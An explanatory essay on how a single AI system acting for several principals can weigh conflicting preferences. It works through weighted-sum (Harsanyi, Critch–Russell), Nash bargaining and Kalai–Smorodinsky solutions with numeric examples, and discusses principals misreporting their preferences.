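# How one AI system can serve several people fairly and resist manipulation: bargaining, social choice and strategic voting

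## One AI system serving several people: the setting and a worked case

Many AI systems act for several people at once. An assistant in a company's group chat takes requests from a manager and an engineer, and a public chatbot uses the same trained model to answer millions of users. When these people want incompatible things, somebody gets less than they wanted. Two older fields deal with such conflicts. Bargaining theory is about how people should divide what they gain by cooperating, and social choice theory is about how a group should turn many preferences into one decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, social choice theory took shape in eighteenth-century France with Condorcet and Borda.

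In economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal. Here the agent is a single AI system, and the principals are the people or institutions it acts for. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) covers principals as different as individuals, companies and states, which jointly build or buy one system and must then settle how much it will favour each of them.

### Who the principals are

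The simplest case is a few users sharing one assistant. Developers train language models mostly on conversations with a single user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on group work in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The interfaces had no separate places for different people, so the researchers had to put everyone's requests, labelled by name, into one user's message. In one test, a chief executive orders the assistant to stop developing a new model, while an engineer asks it to carry on and post progress updates on a personal blog. Conflicts like this made nearly every model worse at carrying out instructions. Accuracy fell from 86% to 62% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 94.2% to 86.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 94.2% to 91.2% for GLM-5.3, which had the best average across all the tests.

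The people in these tests were simulated, and the benchmark supplied the rule for settling conflicts (the person with higher authority wins, within the company's overall goals). Yang and colleagues measured whether models obey such a rule. They left for future work the question of which rule a system should follow, especially among people of equal standing.

Companies are principals too. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products with its API, and the users of those products. An operator may want to make a sale when the user wants a frank price comparison.

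Annotators are the people who judge a model's answers during training. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) distinguish them from the much larger population that the system will affect. Developers have found annotators through marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, so a few contract workers may represent everyone else, including small children, who cannot easily give feedback. OpenAI consulted the public more directly for *Collective alignment* (2025). It surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave, though someone still had to decide how to combine their opinions. The company compared these views with its written rules, found broad agreement, and changed some rules where the two differed.

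### Utilities, policies and fallbacks

To reason about conflicts, we need a way to write down what each principal wants. The simplest is a ranking, a list of the options from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Her ranking doesn't show how much better she thinks Cardiff is. To find out, we can offer her a lottery, which in this field means any option that yields its outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose she finds a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. Then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so if Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok scores 0.75.

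Numbers that work this way are called utilities. A principal ranks lotteries by their expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so multiplying all of a person's utilities by any positive number and adding any constant doesn't change the preferences they describe. For example, Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would describe the same person equally well. This is a problem for anyone who serves two people, because both may have identical numbers for the three cities even though one would love Cardiff and the other would merely dislike it least.

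A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do, possibly at random, in each situation it may observe. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, when no other policy makes one principal better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell use the example of a cake to show why one should compare whole policies rather than single acts. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake none of them has seen. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, based on their own beliefs. Both prefer the second policy, so the half-and-half policy, which is probably most people's first idea of a fair one, is not Pareto-optimal.

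The result depends on the disagreement about the colour. If both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth 15 to each, and halving would be better. When principals agree about the facts, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

Principals also have some idea of what happens if they fail to agree. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) sets each person's utility from not cooperating to zero. We call what a principal gets without agreement the fallback, and a principal's gain from an option is the option's utility minus the fallback's utility. This fixes the zero of each principal's utility scale, but the unit is still arbitrary.

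An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns the principals' reported values into one choice of policy. Majority voting is one example, and dictatorship, which follows one principal's report and ignores the rest, is another. The choice of rule can matter as much as the reports. Conitzer and colleagues give a set of 23 ballots over three options for which three well-known voting methods pick three different winners. A rule is strategyproof if no principal can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

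Most people never write down a utility for anything, so developers infer what people want from comparisons, chiefly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. The developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, usually a second neural network, which gives every answer a score r. They usually relate scores to picks with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. The developers look for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The formula suits annotators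 who share one standard and sometimes make mistakes. But a lead of one point also fits a group in which 73% firmly want A and 27% just as firmly want B. In that case, fitting the score is itself a form of aggregation, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

### Ana, Ben and Cleo

In this example, Ana, Ben and Cleo share one agent, which has to pick one of four options. They agree about the facts, so differences in belief don't affect the choice. The numbers are utilities.

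| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| X | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Z (no agreement) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z is the fallback. Since everyone has utility 0 there, each number in the table is also a gain.

Z is not Pareto-optimal, because X and Y each leave all three people better off. The other options are Pareto-optimal. Ana and Ben do best under W and Cleo does best under Y, so moving away from either option leaves someone worse off. X needs more checking, because the agent may also randomise, and a lottery between W and Y might beat it. If the lottery picks W with probability 2/15 and Y otherwise, Cleo expects exactly 3, the same as under X. Ana and Ben expect about 7.9 each, which is less than the 9 and 8 they get under X. A higher chance of W would push Cleo below 3, and a lower one would leave Ana and Ben with even less. Putting some probability on Z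 only makes the lottery worse, so no lottery beats X.

Efficiency therefore rules out doing nothing, but it doesn't help choose among the three efficient options, where the principals have most at stake. Ana's result ranges from 6 to 20 across those options, and Cleo's from −10 to 5. Choosing among them requires another criterion. People who have worked on the problem tend to want one that gives fair shares, ruins no one, and doesn't reward lying. They disagree about what each of these requires and which to give up when they conflict.

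### Fair shares

Moving from X to Y takes 3 from Ana and 2 from Ben and gives 2 to Cleo. Someone who wants the gains to be as even as possible will make the move, since (6, 6, 5) is nearly level. Someone who wants the largest total will refuse, since the total falls from 20 to 17, and would rather the agent chose W, where the total is 30.

The totals depend on units that nobody has justified. If we multiply all of Cleo's utilities by ten, the new numbers describe her preferences, including those over lotteries, just as accurately as the old ones. But W now totals −60, X totals 47 and Y totals 62, so W has gone from the highest total to the lowest although no one's preferences have changed. Whether Y is "nearly level" also depends on the units, because its utilities are now (6, 6, 50). Anyone who wants fair shares therefore needs either a justified way to compare Cleo's points with Ana's or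 a rule whose choice does not depend on the units.

### No ruin for anyone

Under W, Cleo ends up 10 below what she would have had with no agreement, while Ana and Ben gain 40 between them. On one view, a large enough gain to others can justify such a loss. On another, the agent owes every principal a floor, a minimum it must secure no matter how much the others would gain otherwise, and this rules out W.

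This problem does not arise in Nash's model because he assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Under that assumption, Cleo would refuse W. An AI system with the power to act for all three could choose W without her consent unless someone builds in a restriction against it.

Lotteries make the demand harder to state. Suppose the agent chooses W with probability 1/3 and Y with probability 2/3. Ana and Ben each expect about 10.7, more than X gives them. Cleo expects 0, the same as her fallback, but has a one in three chance of ending at −10. Whether this breaches a floor at zero depends on whether the floor applies to her expected utility before the draw or to the utility she ends up with. We can't tell from the utility numbers which of these the floor should cover, or whether −10 means a minor disappointment or a bankruptcy.

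### No reward for lying

So far we have assumed that the table is common knowledge. Nash likewise assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes. A real agent knows only what its principals report or what it can infer from their behaviour. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people who know this may have a reason to misrepresent what they want.

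Suppose the agent adds up the reported utilities and picks the option with the largest total. With honest reports it picks W. Cleo can report −25 for W instead of her true −10. W's total then drops to 15, the agent picks X, and Cleo's true utility rises from −10 to 3. If she also reports 9 for Y, Y totals 21 against 20 for X, and she gets her true favourite. Ana can respond by doubling her reported utility for W, which raises W's total to 35, so W wins again. After a few rounds of this, the reports no longer match anyone's true utilities.

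Accepting only rankings would stop people from exaggerating with large numbers, but they can falsify rankings too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a vote by 15 people on four options under the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place on each ballot. With honest ballots, option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter, who likes a third option best but prefers x to z, moves x up to first place on her ballot and z down to last, and x then wins by 52 to 51.

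The demands also conflict. Suppose the agent first rules out every option that leaves someone below the fallback, then picks the remaining option with the largest total. If everyone reports honestly, it rules out W and picks X. If Cleo falsely reports that X would leave her at −1, the agent also rules out X and picks Y, which raises her from 3 to 5 but lowers Ana by 3 and Ben by 2. Cleo needs the first step to protect her from W, but it also gives her a reason to overstate her losses, and an agent that sees only her reports cannot tell whether a reported −1 is true.

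## The weighted-sum view: be efficient and fix the weights

The simplest way to serve several principals is to give each a weight, multiply each principal's utility by their weight, and choose the option with the largest total. With equal weights, this rule picks W for Ana, Ben and Cleo and leaves Cleo at −10. Defenders of weighted sums need not defend that choice. They claim that an efficient agent already acts as if it were adding up utilities with some set of weights, so its principals might as well choose the weights deliberately.

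### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi gave the classic argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, that whoever judges what is best for the group does too, and that this judge finds two lotteries equally good whenever every member of the group does. It follows that the judge's utility for any option is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

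The result looks surprising because none of the assumptions involves adding people's utilities. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains where the addition comes from with an example about fruit. Here, Alice and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Alice's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. On the judge's scale, giving each of them a banana scores 1 and giving each of them a coconut scores 0. We want to find x, the judge's score for giving Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry.

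The judge can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Alice an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Alice has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither cares which toss the judge picks, so by the third assumption the judge rates the two equally. The first is worth x/2 to the judge. The second is worth half the score of "apple for Alice, coconut for Bob" plus half the score of "coconut for Alice, strawberry for Bob". So x is the sum of those two scores.

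In the first case Bob always gets a coconut, so only Alice's preferences matter. To her, an apple is as good as a lottery that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. The judge's score is therefore a × w, where w is the score for giving Alice a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, the score in the other case is s × v, where v is the score for giving Bob a banana and Alice a coconut. Hence x = aw + sv, a weighted sum. The weights w and v measure how much the judge cares about giving one person the best outcome while the other gets the worst, and the assumptions don't fix them.

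This proof assumes that every combination of fruits is possible. Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption without stating it, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk. Real options often don't include every combination (for example, no option gives Ana 20 and Cleo 5). Mathematicians have since proved the theorem without the assumption, but then more than one set of weights may fit. The 1955 assumptions also allow negative weights, which would make the agent treat harming someone as good in itself. Harsanyi noted that ruling them out takes a further assumption. It is enough to assume that an option is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

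One can also reject the assumptions. Suppose the agent has one dose of medicine that Alice and Bob need equally, worth 1 to whoever gets it. With equal weights, giving it to Alice or to Bob scores 1, and tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, but no weighted sum of these utilities can rank it above both giving the dose to Alice and giving it to Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite the economist Peter Diamond as one of those who for this kind of reason deny that moral judgements must follow expected utility.

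Scholars also dispute what the utilities measure. They come from choices between lotteries, so they include each person's attitude to risk. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with 5 units of well-being each have a higher total utility (about 4.5) than one person with 10 and another with 0 (about 3.2), although total well-being is the same. The economist Amartya Sen therefore objected that the theorem does not by itself support utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree. This matters less for an agent whose job is to satisfy its principals' preferences, but it means "maximise the weighted sum" can stand for quite different moral positions.

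### Why every efficient policy has weights

Another argument for weights, from Critch and Russell, does not require a judge of what is best for the group. It assumes only that the agent's policy is Pareto-optimal and that the agent can randomise between policies at the start. Their polytope lemma then implies that the policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

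To see why, plot every policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the agent can follow either of two policies, it can also toss a coin (fair or biased) and follow whichever one comes up. The result lies on the straight line between the two points, so the set of achievable points has no dents or holes. With finitely many steps, actions and observations, it is a polygon. (A polytope is the same kind of shape in any number of dimensions, one for each principal.)

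A Pareto-optimal policy corresponds to some point p. The points that are better than p for both Alice and Bob form a region that extends up and to the right without end. None of these points is achievable, because p is Pareto-optimal. Neither the polygon nor this region has any dents, and a straight line can separate any two such shapes that don't overlap. All points on a straight line have the same weighted sum for some choice of weights, so there are weights, not both zero, for which no point in the polygon has a larger sum than any point in the region. The region contains points as close to p as we like, so no achievable point has a larger sum than p. Neither weight can be negative, because sums in the region would then fall without limit as we moved up or to the right, and would drop below those in the polygon. Dividing both weights by their total makes them add up to 1, which completes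 the proof.

The converse holds if both weights are positive. Any policy with the largest weighted sum is then Pareto-optimal, since a policy that helped one person without hurting the other would have a larger sum. This gives a quicker way to confirm that no lottery beats X: with weight 1 for Ana and Ben and 2 for Cleo, X totals 23, against 20 for W and 22 for Y. But if Bob's weight is zero, the agent is indifferent between giving Alice and Bob (5, 0) and (5, 3), so it may choose (5, 0), which is not Pareto-optimal. Critch and Russell state the lemma in both directions, which requires a weaker definition of Pareto-optimal, under which a policy fails only if some other policy is better for everyone.

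### Principals who disagree about the facts

So far we could assume that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. The lemma still holds when they disagree, because it applies to each principal's expected utility calculated from that principal's own beliefs. But disagreement changes how an efficient agent behaves once it starts to observe the world.

Critch and Russell describe each principal's view as a separate model of the agent's task, containing the principal's utilities, their beliefs about how the world responds to actions, and their beliefs about what the agent will observe. They assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Let h be what the agent has done and observed so far. Their main theorem is that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the agent at every step takes the action a with the largest value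 of

w₁ × P₁(h) × E₁(a, h) + w₂ × P₂(h) × E₂(a, h).

The caveat about zero weights applies here too. P₁(h) is the probability that principal 1 would have assigned in advance to the agent's observations, given the actions it took. E₁(a, h) is the utility that principal 1 now expects if the agent does a and then continues with its policy. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for principal 2. Critch and Russell call the formula a backward recursion because the value of acting now depends on what the agent will do later, so one solves the last step first and works backwards.

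Under this formula, the agent judges how good an action is for each principal by that principal's own beliefs, even if the other principal thinks those beliefs are silly. The weights also shift as the agent makes observations. If principal 1 gave the observations three times the probability that principal 2 did, the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's triples.

The proof imagines that before the agent starts, someone tosses a coin that lands heads with probability w₁ and hides the result from the agent. If it lands heads, the world works as principal 1 believes and the agent's job is to maximise principal 1's utility. If it lands tails, the same holds for principal 2. The agent's expected utility in this imaginary problem is exactly the weighted sum in the lemma, so an efficient policy for two principals is also the best policy for one agent facing this problem. Such an agent should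 use what it observes to infer how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, its probability for heads is proportional to w₁ × P₁(h), which is the shifting weight in the formula. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) calls the coin a fiction, since being right about the facts doesn't make someone's values correct. If the principals share the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the weights don't change and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

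### The cake bet

The simplest case is the cake from earlier, which Alice is 90% sure is red and Bob is 90% sure is green. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, and half is worth 20. Suppose the robot starts with equal weights and sees a red cake. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If the cake is green, Bob likewise gets it. The formula therefore produces the bet that both of them preferred to an even split, since each of them expects 27 from it instead of 20.

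No agent with fixed weights could do this. Suppose the robot gives Alice's utility a weight r and Bob's 1 − r, whatever the colour. The whole cake for Alice scores 30r, halves score 20, and the whole cake for Bob scores 30(1 − r). If r is above 2/3, Alice always gets everything and Bob expects 0. If r is below 1/3, Bob always gets everything and Alice expects 0. In between, the robot always cuts the cake in half and both expect 20. At exactly 2/3, halving the cake ties with giving it all to Alice, and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But Bob never gets more than half, so he can't expect more than 20. The same goes for Alice at 1/3. So for every value of r, at least one of them expects no more than 20, well short of 27.

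This is consistent with the lemma, whose fixed weights apply to whole policies, compared before the robot has seen anything. By that measure, the bet wins by 27 to 20. Only the weights the robot applies after looking at the cake have to change.

The size of the disagreement matters too. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 to each, so they would rather share, which is worth 20. With these utilities, each must be more than two thirds sure to prefer the bet, because half a cake is worth two thirds of a whole one.

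### The 2018 implementation

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent of this kind. They adapted FrozenLake, a standard test environment where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, to include two types of goal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. They computed the agent's policy in advance with a standard approximate method, then ran it in both the non-slippery and the slippery world.

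In the world without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move raised Principal 1's weight relative to Principal 2's, because Principal 1 had given success a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8. By the ninth frame, the agent had made eight successful moves in a row, which cut Principal 2's relative weight to 0.8⁸, or about 17% of its starting value, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

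A weight of zero can never recover, because every later update multiplies it. Principal 1 lost all influence over the agent because it was certain a move would succeed, and the move failed. If it had allowed a 1% chance of failure, the same failed move would have cut Principal 1's relative weight by a factor of 20, and the weight could have recovered later. Smaller errors also add up, but more slowly. After twenty successful moves, Principal 2 would have about 1% of its original relative weight.

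Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect as the agent went along, since a principal who expects nothing more may be tempted to end the cooperation. At each point, they simulated the rest of the task 100 times in the world that the losing principal believed in. Principal 2 would have stayed optimistic until the ninth frame, when the agent turned and the principal's expected reward fell sharply. Principal 1 would have seen immediately after the slip that the agent would never reach goal 1.

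The experiment confirms that the mathematics can be computed and gives the expected behaviour in a toy world. It doesn't show how people would react, because the principals were two sets of assumptions written by the researchers, not people who could complain, renegotiate or switch the agent off.

### Should an agent settle bets like these?

Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, one person gets 30 and the other gets 0, for a total of 30. If they had shared, the total would have been 40. Both expected to gain from the bet only because at least one of them was badly wrong about the odds.

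In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler argue that this greatly weakens the usual case for efficiency. Nobody has made a mistake when two people trade because their tastes differ, since tastes can't be wrong, but somebody may well have when they trade because their beliefs conflict. The paper proposes a stricter test, in which a change counts as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and some single set of beliefs would lead everyone to prefer it. The cake bet fails this test because Alice would want it only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3, so no shared belief can satisfy both. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the test may be too narrow for people who face ambiguity, meaning roughly that they can't put exact probabilities on events.

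Defenders reply that each principal accepted the bet in advance. Both wanted it, each knew what the other believed, and an agent that insisted on halving the cake would be overruling both of its owners. Critch goes further and says that the principals must agree to shifting weights or forgo improvements that both want. A deal that looks better to both sides is also more likely to be signed. This matters to Critch and Russell because they worry that two nations that can't agree on a policy for a shared AI system will each build their own and race to finish first, leaving less time to make either one safe.

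This seems a good reply for companies or states that negotiate with good advice and roughly equal information. It is much weaker for the millions of users of a public chatbot, who never agreed to stake their influence on their forecasts. It also assumes that people have finished learning from each other. If Alice found out that Bob had peeked at the cake, she should change her mind about its colour instead of betting against him. Critch admits that his model does not cover this, and suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for what he knows.

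Critch and Russell concede that such contracts, even when freely accepted, work only if the principals remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. A company that lost all its weight in the first week would have a strong reason to try to leave the contract. Setting a minimum weight for each principal would limit how much anyone could lose, but the principals would then have to give up some bets that they all want.

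### Choosing the weights

Ana, Ben and Cleo agree about the facts, so their weights stay fixed once someone sets them. If Ana and Ben each have a weight of 1 and Cleo has a weight of c, the weighted totals are 40 − 10c for W, 17 + 3c for X, 12 + 5c for Y and 0 for Z.

| Cleo's weight | W | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 17 | W |
| 2 | 20 | 23 | 22 | X |
| 3 | 10 | 26 | 27 | Y |

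The agent picks W when c is below 23/13 (about 1.77), X when c is between 23/13 and 2.5, and Y when c is above 2.5, with ties at the two thresholds. So the dispute between the three principals becomes a dispute about the value of c, which efficiency doesn't determine.

A weight has a moral meaning only if the principals' utilities share a scale, so a weight of 2 does not by itself mean that Cleo counts morally twice as much as Ana. If we again multiply all of Cleo's utilities by ten, the thresholds fall to about 0.18 and 0.25.

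When options tie, the weights don't determine what the agent does. When c is exactly 23/13, every lottery between W and X has the same total. One such lottery gives W a probability of 3/13 and X a probability of 10/13. Cleo then expects 0, the same as her fallback, while Ana expects about 11.5 and Ben about 10.8. This lottery is efficient, and people might well want it as a compromise, but no choice of weights picks it alone. Critch lists this among the limits of his method. He suggests altering the utilities very slightly so that the edge of the achievable set curves and each set of weights picks a single point.

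Defenders of the weighted sum answer that fairness belongs in the choice of weights. In a note to his 1955 paper, Harsanyi wrote that his postulates still allow concerns about distribution to influence the weights. Someone who thinks that the agent must not sacrifice Cleo can set c at 2. This is a fair reply to the charge that weighted sums ignore fairness, but choosing the weights then requires a separate judgment about what is fair. The person who chose 2 presumably looked at the table, decided that W was unacceptable, and found a number that avoids it. With different options, the same weight might still ruin Cleo. If W gave Ana and Ben 30 each, it would total 40 at that weight and win easily.

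Harsanyi's more principled suggestion was that we should choose as we would if we had an equal chance of being any of the people affected, with their tastes as well as their circumstances. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace this idea to a few lines of his 1953 paper. It leads to equal weights, provided that we can put everyone's utilities on one scale. If the numbers in the table were already on one scale, W would be worth 10 on average, X about 6.7 and Y about 5.7, so the impartial chooser would take W and accept a one in three chance of being Cleo.

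Critch leaves open how to choose the weights. He points out that a policy that serves player 1 and ignores player 2 is Pareto-optimal, but that no two nations would agree to it. His theorem also doesn't account for each side's fallback, meaning what it could get by walking away, and he warns that principals may exaggerate their fallbacks to win a larger weight. His result does, however, let the principals bargain over a few weights instead of every action the agent might take. One way to set the weights is the Nash rule, which picks the option with the largest product of the principals' gains over their fallbacks.

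## The bargaining view: share the gains over the fallback

Principals who bargain can refuse a deal, so any agreement must leave each of them at least as well off as the fallback. They bargain only over how to divide the gains. The Nash rule therefore discards every option that leaves someone below the fallback before it compares the products of their gains.

Suppose Alice and Bob equally need the single dose of medicine, and the fallback is that neither gets it. Giving it to Alice yields a gain of 1 for her and 0 for Bob, so the product is 0, and it is also 0 if Bob gets the dose. A coin toss gives each an expected gain of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. The Nash rule therefore ranks the coin toss above giving the dose to either person outright, which no weighted sum of their gains could do.

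### Nash's axioms

Nash described a bargaining problem between two people by the pairs of utilities they can reach together, including by lottery, and the pair they get without a deal. A solution picks one pair from every such problem. He didn't start from the product. He listed properties that a reasonable solution should have, and they can be put as four axioms:

- Efficiency: the chosen pair is Pareto-optimal.
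- Symmetry: if swapping the two people leaves the problem unchanged, both gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which option wins.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the winner and the fallback remain, the winner still wins.

The only solution that satisfies all four is the pair with the largest product of gains. The proof has five steps. We set both fallbacks to zero, so that utilities are gains, and assume that both people can gain something.

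First, only one pair has the largest product. If (2, 6) and (6, 2) were both best, with a product of 12, a coin toss between them would give (4, 4), with a product of 16. A coin toss between any two different pairs with equal products also gives a larger product. Call the best pair (a, b).

Second, divide all of Alice's utilities by a and all of Bob's by b. This doesn't change which outcome is chosen, because of scale invariance. The pair with the largest product is now (1, 1).

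Third, no achievable pair now adds up to more than 2. Suppose (2.8, 0.2) were achievable. Its own product is only 0.56, but a lottery with a 10% chance of it and a 90% chance of (1, 1) gives (1.18, 0.92), whose product is about 1.09. That is more than 1, the product at (1, 1), which was supposed to be the largest. In general, moving a small probability ε from (1, 1) to a pair (x, y) changes the product by about ε(x + y − 2), so any pair that adds up to more than 2 leads to the same contradiction.

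Fourth, we add imaginary options until swapping Alice and Bob leaves the set of pairs unchanged, with no pair adding up to more than 2. In this larger problem, symmetry requires equal gains, and efficiency then requires (1, 1).

The fifth step removes the imaginary options. The pair (1, 1) is still available, so by the independence axiom it is also the solution to the original problem. Undoing the rescaling turns it back into (a, b).

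The same argument works for three or more people. It derives the product of gains from the axioms rather than assuming that multiplying gains is fair, so anyone who objects to the product has to reject an axiom. Symmetry is the only axiom about fairness, and it is rather weak, since it covers only people whose positions are interchangeable. It does not account for need or for whether someone came by a strong fallback honestly. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself.

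### What the Nash rule picks for Ana, Ben and Cleo

W leaves Cleo at −10, so the Nash rule discards it before multiplying the gains. Without this step, two of the three people could lose and the product could still be positive (gains of −5, −5 and 1 multiply to 25). X has a product of 9 × 8 × 3 = 216 and Y has 6 × 6 × 5 = 180, so the rule picks X among the single options.

A lottery between X and Y does slightly better than X alone. If the agent picks X with probability p and Y otherwise, Ana's expected gain is 6 + 3p, Ben's is 6 + 2p and Cleo's is 5 − 2p. The product is largest when p is about 0.86, which gives expected gains of 8.57, 7.72 and 3.28 and a product of about 217.3. A designer who dislikes randomness would lose little by choosing X. Cleo ends up above her fallback whichever option is drawn, but the rule doesn't guarantee this in general because it depends only on expected gains.

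Multiplying Cleo's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the choice stays the same. With the equal-weight sum, the same rescaling moved the choice from W to Y.

### The weights that come with it

Efficiency alone doesn't determine Cleo's weight, but the Nash rule does, because the third step of the proof holds for any number of people. If we divide each person's utilities by their gain under the Nash rule, everyone gets 1 from the Nash choice, so its total equals the number of people. No option has a higher total. The Nash choice therefore maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain under the Nash rule.

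Here the weights are 1/8.57 for Ana, 1/7.72 for Ben and 1/3.28 for Cleo. If we set Ana's weight to 1, Ben's is about 1.11 and Cleo's about 2.61. The weighted gains are:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.78 | 1.52 | 3 |
| 86% X, 14% Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

W totals only about 1.9, so the agent wouldn't want to mix in any chance of W even if the rule allowed it.

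The person who gains least, measured in her own units, has the largest weight, but those units are arbitrary, so this doesn't show that the rule favours the needy. Bargaining supplies the missing weights, but we can't know them before solving the problem, because they depend on the gains that the rule selects.

### Two rival solutions

The independence axiom has drawn the most criticism. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose between gains of (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), or any lottery over them. The Nash rule picks (75, 75). Now someone finds a new option worth (100, 70). The product of its gains is 7,000, against 5,625 for (75, 75), so the rule switches to it. Bob's gain falls from 75 to 70, even though the most he could get for any given gain to Alice is at least as high as before, and usually higher.

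*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) proposes axioms that rule this out. It keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, but replaces the independence axiom with individual monotonicity: if the options expand while the other person's best possible gain stays the same, you must not lose. For two people, the only solution that satisfies these axioms gives each the same fraction of their best possible gain. In the example, that best gain is 100 for both people, before and after the discovery. The solution gives each of them 75 at first and about 77 afterwards, through a lottery between (100, 70) and (0, 100).

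With more than two people, no solution can satisfy all four axioms, according to a 1979 proof by the economist Alvin Roth cited in *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026). The usual alternative makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It satisfies a weaker version of monotonicity.

Each principal's best gain is the most they could expect from any lottery that leaves no one below the fallback in expectation. This is about 11.5 for Ana and 10.8 for Ben, both from a lottery between W and X, and 5 for Cleo, from Y. The repaired solution picks X with probability 0.76 and Y otherwise. Ben and Cleo each get 70% of their best gain, and Ana gets 72% because lowering her share to 70% wouldn't help anyone.

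If W disappears, Ana's best falls to 9 and Ben's to 8. The solution now picks X with a probability of only 0.45, and Ana loses about 0.9 even though the agent never picked W. This can happen because the solution does not satisfy the independence axiom. One can defend this, since how much Ana is conceding may depend on what she could have hoped for. But then the agent has to decide which hopes count, including whether to count W, which Cleo would never have accepted.

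Kalai's egalitarian solution (1977) gives everyone the same gain, as large as possible. Its main attraction, according to Han and colleagues, is strong monotonicity, which means that no one loses when new options appear and the fallback stays the same. It is not scale invariant, and it is efficient only in the weak sense that no other option is better for everybody. In our case, exactly equal gains would mean 5 each, so the agent would have to discard one unit of Ana's utility and one of Ben's. The version that maximises the smallest gain picks Y.

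| Solution | What it gives up | Choice | Gains (Ana, Ben, Cleo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Individual monotonicity | 86% X, 14% Y | 8.6, 7.7, 3.3 |
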